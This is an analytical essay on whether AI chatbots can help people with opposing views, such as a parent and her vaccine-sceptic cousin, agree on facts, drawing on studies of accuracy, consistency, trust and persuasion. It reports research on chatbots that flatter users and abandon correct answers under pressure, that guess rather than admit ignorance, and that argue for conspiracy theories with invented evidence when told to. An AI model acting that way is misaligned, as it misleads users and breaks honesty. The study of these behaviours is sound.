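*Interests* remain useful evidence. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest because they face no social or economic pressures. That may be true of the software, but a company that sells advertisements beside its answers faces considerable economic pressure. The parent can find out how a company makes its money more easily than she can assess its model, although knowing this won't help her decide which answers to doubt.

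*Track records* carry over best to AI and may even work better than they do for people. Researchers can put ten thousand questions to a chatbot and score the answers, which nobody can do with a paediatrician. But a good record with recipes is weak evidence of reliability on vaccines, and the company may replace the model next month. Goldman thought that proven experts lend some credibility to the people they train. An old model's record lends less to its successor, since a change that improves some answers can make others worse.

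The remaining kind of evidence, *agreement*, depends on how independent the sources are.

### How much agreement proves

Suppose the parent thinks yes and no are equally likely answers to a question about the vaccine, and asks three sources that are each right 80 percent of the time. All three say yes. If the sources are independent, the chance that all three say yes is 0.8³, or 0.512, when yes is correct and 0.2³, or 0.008, when it is wrong, so the odds that they are right are 64 to 1. If two of them copy the first, their agreement was guaranteed, and the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as from the first source alone.

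She will often not know whether they copied. If there is a 50 percent chance that all three answers come from one source, the chance that all three are yes is 0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.656, when yes is correct. When yes is wrong, the chance is 0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.104. Dividing the first figure by the second gives odds of about 6.3 to 1.

| How the three agreeing sources are related | Odds that they are right | Probability |
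|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10% chance that all copy one source | About 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 50% chance that all copy one source | About 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
| All copy one source | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even a small chance of copying greatly weakens agreement as evidence, partly because agreement is itself a sign of copying. If the parent starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the sources all copied one source, hearing three yeses should raise that estimate to about 66 percent. Further agreement then makes the answer less likely to be right. With ten yeses and the same starting estimate, the probability that the sources are right is only 82 percent.

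Goldman showed that a second opinion adds no evidence if its holder is just as likely to follow the first opinion when it is wrong as when it is right, even if she follows it only 40 percent of the time. Her opinion adds evidence when she has some chance of catching the first source's mistake. She might reach her answer separately, or she might start from the first source's reasons and look hard for problems with them. A chatbot that merely repeats a medical summary does neither, but if it also checked the summary's figures against the original study, it could find a misplaced decimal point.

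Language models fall between independent sources and copies. Suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are correlated, on true and false claims alike, as much as Gorbett and colleagues found with one method (0.36 within a family of models, 0.26 across families). If the two agree, the probability that they are right is about 88 percent for models from the same family and 89 percent for models from different ones, compared with 94 percent for two independent sources. A second chatbot's agreement therefore gives the parent some evidence, but she gains very little by choosing one from another company.

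*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so better models may not be more independent. If accuracy is all that matters, they may not need to be. One source that is right 95 percent of the time gives odds of 19 to 1 that its answer is correct, which is better than the 16 to 1 from two independent sources that agree and are each right 80 percent of the time. But when the single source is wrong, there may be no other source to contradict it.

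### Whether the company can answer for the chatbot

A chatbot cannot lose its licence or feel ashamed of an error, but the company that runs it can lose customers and lawsuits. Freiman notes that philosophers often explain trust in technology as trust in the people responsible for it. On this view, trusting a bridge means trusting the people who built and maintain it. Many people share responsibility for an AI's answers, including those who wrote the training data, rated the answers or built the product, so it may be hard to say which of them should answer for a particular sentence about vaccines.

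Sparrow and Flenady think a person can vouch for a machine without understanding every detail of it. It may be enough that she has seen it work reliably over time and has a record of sound judgement. They also warn that it can be unfair to hold people responsible for claims they had no way to verify. It is therefore more reasonable to ask a company to answer for its chatbot's general accuracy than to expect it to check each sentence in advance. The company could, for example, publish error rates for different kinds of medical question, as a thermometer's maker states a range of error.

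Published error rates would help the parent decide how much to rely on the chatbot, but they would not help a statistician who has found one wrong figure. Karnatak and colleagues argue that users must also be able to see what evidence supports a particular claim, how strongly it supports it, and how to question or correct the answer. Citations alone are not enough, because the cited source may not support the claim, and a user who finds a mistake may have no way to get it fixed. A company could provide a way to question and correct answers even though nobody there wrote them.

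Answerability therefore mainly makes errors easier to correct. It also improves accuracy if errors cost the company more than preventing them would. Independence improves accuracy because separate sources can expose each other's mistakes. This also helps with correction, since someone has to notice an error before anyone can be asked to fix it. Neither answerability nor independence guarantees that people will accept an answer. The cousin might reject an answer that several independent research groups had reached, and both women might accept one from a chatbot that offers no way to challenge it.

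## Whether AI systems give accurate answers, and the same answer to everyone

Chatbots can help the parent and her cousin agree on the truth about the measles vaccine only if the answers are accurate and much the same for both women. Researchers tested accuracy and consistency many times in 2025 and 2026, and published failure rates from 0 to 90 percent. The rates differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

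### False claims and routine questions

In August 2026 the US public broadcaster NPR published a test of how chatbots and search engines handle foreign propaganda, which it had run with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025, and NPR put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers (7 percent). In 18 of 120 searches (15 percent), the relevant links on the first page gave only the false version.

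The AI summaries that search engines put above their links failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and answered most of them correctly, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Google objected that many of the answers NPR classed as failures still gave useful context, and that people rarely ask questions like these. More Americans read AI summaries than use chatbots, so the chatbots' score is a poor guide to the accuracy of what most people see.

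For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026, collecting 2,400 answers, half of them in Spanish, about voting in ten US states. The chatbots handled false claims better than ordinary questions. When a question assumed a disputed claim, for example about noncitizens voting, no chatbot affirmed the claim more than 4 percent of the time in English. But 29 percent of the English answers to ordinary questions, such as what identification a voter needs, were incomplete, outdated or wrong. About 12 percent could have seriously misled a voter, and two answers from Meta's chatbot gave the wrong date for election day.

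A likely reason is that fact-checkers cover well-known falsehoods but not details like a county's deadline for mail ballots. Abu-Fadel mentions research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected false stories 93 percent of the time if a certified fact-checker had addressed them, and 76 percent of the time if none had. Fact-checkers have spent many years examining the claim that vaccines cause autism, so the parent should expect a better answer about that than about which vaccines her state currently requires for nursery, especially while federal policy is changing.

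### Why the error rates differ so much

States United put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search in two rounds for *AI and Elections* (2026). *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a much larger study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, with more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

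In the broadest test, the European Broadcasting Union's 2025 project *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports the main results.

| Source | Date | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | September–October 2025 | A verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
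| States United | January–February 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | An incomplete, outdated or wrong answer | 29% in English |
| Gardner | October 2026 | A wrong or outdated fact about voting rules | 13.9% |
| Bloomberg Government | May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
| Bloomberg Government | May 2026 | A failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources in an answer about elections | 90% |
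| DW | 2025 | A major factual error | 20% |
| DW | 2025 | A significant problem of any kind, including poor sourcing | Almost half |

States United's figure of zero counts only false statements, not omissions. In the same round, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor. De la Fuente and colleagues marked down answers that left out a step if skipping it could get a voter's ballot rejected. They also chose several of their ten states because the rules there had recently changed or were being contested in court, which makes mistakes more likely.

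Measuring accuracy by the share of answers with at least one error makes long answers look bad. If each answer contains 20 separate claims, each 98 percent likely to be right, and the errors are independent, then about 33 percent of answers (1 − 0.98²⁰) will contain an error even though nearly every claim is true. How much an error matters depends on which claim is wrong, since a mistake about the deadline for mail voting can make someone lose their vote, while one about its history is harmless.

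Accuracy also varies by product. Gardner found that one in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the ordinary website.

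Newer products are not always more accurate. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that leading chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of its questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated the falsehood nearly doubled, to 35 percent. Answering every question gave the chatbots more chances to be wrong. Most could also search the web by August 2025, and their searches led them to sites that propagandists had set up for chatbots to find.

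### Evidence, reasoning and guessing

Giving a model better evidence can improve its fact-checking more than switching to a more capable model. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which Matthew DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had rated over 18 years. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each claim had received. The researchers scored them using macro F1, which averages performance across the six ratings and equals 1 for a perfect result.

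The models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when they relied on what they had learned in training. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the ratings were equally common. Models that reasoned at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find anything useful. The best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles.

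The low scores slightly exaggerate the problem, because a model that rated a "Mostly False" claim "False" got no credit, even though that answer would hardly have misled anyone. The high score is also less impressive than it looks, because the summaries came from the articles in which PolitiFact had explained its ratings. It mainly shows that a model can find and repeat a human verdict, which is still useful to the parent but depends on someone having already checked the claim.

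Companies already use this approach. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT's answers to American voters draw on data that Democracy Works compiles with state and local election officials. Fact-checkers' articles can have a similar effect without any formal arrangement. The British charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false stories circulating online, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing Full Fact's own article, but others kept making errors after Full Fact had published. Full Fact chose subjects on which misinformation was already spreading, so the count doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong in general.

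Chatbots also differ in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this as a share of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

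These rates cover only the questions a model could not answer correctly, so the share of all its replies that are wrong is smaller. If a model knew the answers to 80 percent of the questions (a hypothetical figure) and guessed on 59 percent of the rest, about 12 percent of its replies would be wrong. If it guessed on 4 percent of the rest, less than 1 percent would be wrong. The low rates also count against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that a model must always produce a judgement. Because the rates differ, two people with the same obscure question could get an invented answer from one company's model and "I don't know" from another's.

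### The same question asked twice

A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on different days. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods on sensitive subjects such as support for asylum seekers. But some presented old rules as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answer to a question clearly changed from one day to another.

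This variation makes some comparisons between companies unreliable. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, so each chatbot gave 150 answers to routine questions in English. Four of the six chatbots gave complete and correct answers 61 to 66 percent of the time, and chance alone could explain the differences among them. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between those four and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which gave complete and correct answers 89 percent of the time.

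A company can also change its product for everyone at once. During States United's second round, around February 2, 2026, Google's AI search began to answer many election questions with a bare list of links. Before the change, 55.6 percent of its answers mentioned the state's official election website, but none of the lists did. Models' descriptions of people also change. Fortune (2025) reports on a study led by Sarah Cen of models' answers during the 2024 US election. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent", and Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers caution that the news may not have caused these shifts.

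The language of a question probably affects the answer more than the day it is asked. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, 71 percent of English answers to routine questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of Spanish ones. In Gardner's study, 32 percent of the voting questions in Spanish got no proper answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English, largely because they drew on different sources in each language. Two neighbours in Texas could therefore get different answers about the same election because one asked in Spanish.

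### Chatbots with different politics

People on opposite sides might also choose different chatbots. The largest measured difference of this kind is between chatbots from different countries. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots mostly failed by declining to answer, so their users were more likely to get no correction than a different account.

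Western chatbots differ less, and mainly in their opinions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier research, reports that most large models lean slightly left on average, but that a single model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. Burn-Murdoch reported that the main chatbots nudge users away from extreme positions. Language Log notes that he based his comparison on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. This lets him compare the positions that chatbots favour with the spread of public opinion, but not test whether the chatbots are accurate, because a chatbot could be moderate about everything and still get the number of immigrants wrong.

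The best-known attempt to build a separate reference source is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers biased to the left. Many of its early articles closely followed Wikipedia's, so readers would often have found the same facts in both on uncontroversial subjects. The two can differ on contested subjects, where Wikipedia's volunteers can argue over an article and change it, while xAI's own system decides what Grokipedia says. But an owner's politics do not guarantee a separate set of facts, and Grok has often agreed with professional fact-checkers when X users ask it about posts.

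### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Even if both women use the same chatbot, it may answer them differently because of how they ask. Post-training rewards answers that raters like. Raters usually choose between two answers, and a second model learns from these choices to score the chatbot's answers in their place. Raters sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with the user, so an answer can score higher for agreeing even if it is no more accurate.

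A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a chatbot. Suppose raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55 percent of the time. In the standard method, the scoring model then learns to give agreement a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, it multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, a chatbot that started out giving the agreeable answer half the time will end up giving it about 88 percent of the time. The 55 percent and the value of β are invented for illustration. Developers can counteract this effect by rewarding accuracy separately.

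Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured flattery in GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They compared the ordinary model with versions instructed to put accuracy first or to flatter. In one test, they recorded how often the model agreed with an opinion the user stated. In another, the model answered factual questions about common misconceptions, and then a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer, often a wrong one.

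| Version of the model | Agreed with the user's opinion | Right about the facts under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to flatter strongly | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The figures in the first column don't necessarily reflect errors, because people can reasonably hold different opinions. The second column matters more for factual disputes. All three versions had learned the same things in training, and a few lines of instruction accounted for the difference between 60 and 82 percent. The ordinary version therefore got many questions wrong that the same model could have answered correctly. Larger models may give in less often, and few users argue as persistently as the simulated one. But the cousin may well do so if her practitioner has taught her a list of objections.

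Models can also adjust their answers when a user mentions her party. The same model may take one position on health care with a Democrat and another with a Republican, though the facts it gives both are often accurate. These adjustments would leave the two sides with the same facts and more confidence in their opposing opinions.

### Whether flattery makes people more extreme

In the experiment that researchers cite most often on this question, Rathje and colleagues (2025) had people talk to chatbots about divisive political issues. Naveed and Fain summarise it as showing that sycophantic conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that ordinary models had no effect on attitudes in that experiment. The effects, which didn't appear every time, came from versions instructed to flatter or to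 challenge people. Brady and Finkel's objection to the conspiracy theory experiments applies here too, since testing specially instructed chatbots shows what a company could build rather than the effects of what people use now.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested an ordinary chatbot with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as choosing investments, forecasting the stock market and supporting a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, some of them talked to the chatbot, and then all of them decided. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chatbot. On questions with a correct answer, it also made people somewhat more accurate. Conlon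 and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

People probably converged because the chatbot gave them information as well as flattery. They converged more when it offered a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. They may also have learned to discount some of the flattery, since people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. A version instructed to be even more sycophantic weakened the effect, but did not leave people measurably further apart than having no chatbot.

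This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can flatter people without dividing them. But it is weaker evidence for the present question because few of the decisions had much to do with anyone's identity. Unlike the cousin, someone inclined to buy shares doesn't usually have a practitioner, a circle of friends and years of argument behind her view.

### Whether people prefer to be flattered

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three chatbots about personal matters. One chatbot agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, and the participants did not know which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the one that agreed, mainly because they felt it understood them. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely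 to say it gave the most objective advice.

In Naveed and Fain's study, 200 people discussed policy questions with different versions of the model. The version that put accuracy first was the most accurate under pressure, but participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. However, they did not like the flattering versions significantly more than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people thought the extra-sycophantic chatbot was less useful than the ordinary one and enjoyed it less.

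People seem to want about as much agreement as chatbots already give them. Conlon and Schwardmann also checked 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. This is some evidence against the argument that advertising will push companies towards ever more flattery, though ChatGPT only began to carry ads in early 2026. The results also don't support the hope that competition will reward accuracy, because users least liked the version that was best at resisting false claims.

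### What two people with opposite views would hear

Suppose the parent asks a leading chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, and her cousin asks it why doctors are hiding the link. In a short conversation, both will probably read that there is no link, because the claim is well known and thoroughly checked, and in the election test chatbots rarely affirmed a false claim just because the question assumed it. The cousin's answer may discuss her reasons for doubt at greater length. If she argues back several times, the chatbot may begin to concede, and the two women could end up with different answers about whether the link exists.

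Two people might get different answers more often on routine questions, for reasons unrelated to politics. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, answers in English were complete and correct 71 percent of the time on average. If two people each have that chance of a complete and correct answer, and their chances are independent, both will get one about half the time, and only one of them will about 41 percent of the time. If the chatbots' errors overlap, the two will get answers of the same quality more often, partly because both answers will more often be incomplete or wrong.

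Most of these experiments began with a blank conversation, whereas a chatbot with memory may have months of notes about the cousin's doubts. States United tried to test something similar by asking Google election questions from an account with a history of browsing sites that cast doubt on elections. But it asked all 79 questions from that account after Google had begun switching to lists of links, so there were no written answers to compare.

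## Whether people on opposing sides accept what an AI tells them

Even if the parent and her cousin get the same accurate answer about the measles vaccine, it won't settle their disagreement unless both believe it. The cousin might dismiss it because it came from a chatbot, or because she thinks the company behind the chatbot is on the other side.

### Trust in AI by party

Few Americans say they trust chatbots about politics, and distrust is about equally common in both parties. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports a survey of 2,954 US adults that the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis ran in October 2025. Only 12 percent trusted political information from AI chatbots most of the time or just about always, compared with 20 percent for social media and 37 percent for traditional media. More than half "almost never" trusted chatbots.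 The share who trusted chatbots was about one in ten among Democrats, Republicans and independents. By contrast, more than half of Democrats but only about a quarter of Republicans trusted traditional media.

Many of these opinions probably rest on little experience. About a fifth of each group had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, and only a third of those users had gone looking for it.

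A later poll found more trust, though it asked a different question. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,585 voters from June 1 to 4, and 57 percent had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. Thirty-nine percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats trusted it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The Center Square, a news service, describes these Republicans and Democrats as trusting AI "a great deal", but the figures probably include everyone with at least some trust, because otherwise hardly any voters would fall between great trust and little or none.

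Republicans and Democrats differ more in their opinions of the companies. Axios reported in May 2026 that, in its annual Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Complaints like Katie Miller's about a "woke" ChatGPT would suggest the opposite. Anthropic, which had publicly quarrelled with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models, had a gap of only 1 point and a much better reputation overall.

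### Trust in the company, the chatbot and the answer

These polls measure different things. A company's reputation reflects what people think of its owners, politics, and effect on jobs and electricity bills. Trust in a chatbot is a general expectation about its answers, and may depend on the subject. Accepting an answer means believing one claim after hearing it. A Democrat may like OpenAI less than she did in 2024 but still use ChatGPT every day and believe what it tells her about side effects.

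People can also act on information from a source they say they distrust. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study in which Cameron Martel and a colleague showed true and false headlines to more than 14,000 Americans. Warning labels from fact-checkers reduced the sharing of false headlines by roughly 25 percent overall, and by more than 16 percent among people with little trust in fact-checkers. Polls may therefore underestimate how readily people will accept an AI's answer. A more direct test is to give people an AI's answer and see whether they change their minds.

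### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged messages for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which was given their reasons and told to talk them out of the belief. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

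In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, and 27 percent of those people ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. In the second experiment, belief fell 12.3 points more than in the control group. The effect had not measurably faded after two months. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the overall drop at about 20 percent. The other figures here come from the original article, so the corrected ones may differ slightly.

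The conversations also weakened beliefs tied to politics. Belief that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election, for example, fell by about 11 points. Even among people with minimal trust in AI, belief fell by an estimated 7 to 14 points, although it tended to fall further among people who trusted AI or institutions more. The drop was smaller, about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

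Two newer experiments tested people within days of a political shooting, when a model had little evidence to cite. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 472 people who held conspiracy beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 who held them about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to the model reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of verified facts. The effect did not differ reliably between the parties. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly insisted that he had not been murdered.

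Some people expect AI to persuade where humans fail because it seems neutral. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conspiracy theories about covid. All the participants who discussed their beliefs were talking to a chatbot, but some thought it was a person. Confidence in the beliefs fell by about 13 points in that group, compared with 7 points among those who knew it was an AI, and the group that thought it was a person saw their partner as more neutral. The study left out 87 people who suspected the deception, but found few differences between them and the rest.

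By contrast, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found the conversations equally effective under either label. That study covered conspiracy theories in general. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when the subject is their health, or that they have become warier of it over time. If the subject explains the difference, a chatbot may have less of an advantage with the cousin than results about the Kennedy assassination suggest. Neither study supports the idea that people change their minds because the source is a machine.

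All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that it is a substantial challenge to get people to discuss their conspiracy theories with an AI at all.

### Talking people into them

If people accept what a chatbot tells them, they may also accept falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, an automated check against the web rated 91 percent of the theories false. In most of the experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence.

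| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the model was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Arguing for the truth did produce large changes more often, at least in the first experiment, where 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. Participants' politics were not reliably related to how far they moved.

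The instruction to be accurate removed roughly two-thirds of the harmful effect and left the useful effect about the same size. This was partly because the model now refused to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of cases, and often argued against it instead. But the instruction weakened the harmful effect even when the model did argue for the theory. The remaining harmful effect came largely from true facts presented misleadingly. For example, a chatbot could accurately tell the cousin that some children develop signs of autism in the months after a vaccination, but leave out that these signs often first appear at that age anyway.

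OpenAI's GPT-5.2 needed no such instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it mostly argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points. So a company can build a model that is hard to use for spreading conspiracy theories, although three of the four leading models in that experiment complied.

Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI had probably misled them, and a model went through the false claims with them in a second conversation. Their belief fell by 19 points, to nearly 6 points below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came immediately and from a model that had access to the whole earlier conversation. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would first have to find out.

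### Fact-checks from a chatbot on the other side

The early evidence on AI fact-checking was discouraging. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw verdicts from human fact-checkers. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe.

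Human fact-checks improved discernment between true and false headlines by 18 percentage points, while fact-checks from ChatGPT made no significant difference. ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. Belief in the 4 mislabelled headlines fell by 12.75 points, and belief in false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by about 9 points.

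Newer chatbots can do much better. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, July 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 705 people, using a newer OpenAI model that could search the web. The researchers built a left-leaning chatbot that drew on outlets such as The Guardian and a right-leaning one that drew on outlets such as Fox News, and told each to reflect its side's principles. Participants rated their trust in a headline on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about it, and rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second people chose one.

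| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot said so | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, and the chatbot said so | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference. In the first experiment, correct verdicts on true headlines raised trust less when both the chatbot and the headline were far from the participant's politics, but there was no such effect for false headlines. Conservatives generally trusted a story less after the left-leaning chatbot told them it was false.

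These results contradict DeVerna and colleagues' finding that AI fact-checks don't help, at least for chatbots set up to fact-check, but they confirm the warning about mistakes. A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered people's trust in it about as much as a right one raised it. If a chatbot labelled 88 percent of true headlines correctly and called the rest false, the changes in the first experiment imply that average trust in true headlines would rise by about 0.7 points (0.88 × 0.93 − 0.12 × 0.96). If it were right only half the time, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. The chatbots in these experiments labelled between 80 and 91 percent of headlines correctly.

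Both chatbots in He and colleagues' experiments also had instructions to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, so they usually reached the same verdict despite their different politics. The experiments therefore show that people will accept a fact from a chatbot that leans the other way, but they don't show what people would do if two chatbots regularly gave them different facts.

### How an answer's manner affects belief

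The way a chatbot talks can also make a wrong answer more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar at Penn State. They told 477 people they would be testing a new health assistant, which then gave them false information, including a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

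Some participants could press a button to check whether evidence supported the answer. Trust fell only among those who pressed it, and a small warning icon alone did not lower it. When checking was optional, nearly half did it. Those people may already have been more doubtful, so the button probably explains only part of the drop. This still bears on the cousin's case, because a friendly manner might get her to listen to an accurate answer that she would have resented from a doctor, but it would also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

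### Warnings that the chatbot is biased

Most of these experiments took place before many people had firm opinions about chatbots' politics, but politicians may lead more people to form them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how such opinions affect persuasion. Their 2,144 American participants held views that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to change participants' minds over three rounds of messages without making up evidence.

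Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data was biased against their party. One version added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had donated to Democrats and once compared Trump to Hitler. Democrats read that he had donated a million dollars to Trump's inauguration. Each group also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

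Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the warning about Altman, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The share of people who completely dropped the mistaken view was 34 percent without the warning and 22 percent with it. The warning's effect did not differ significantly between the parties. People who read the warning kept listening, wrote more, and argued back.

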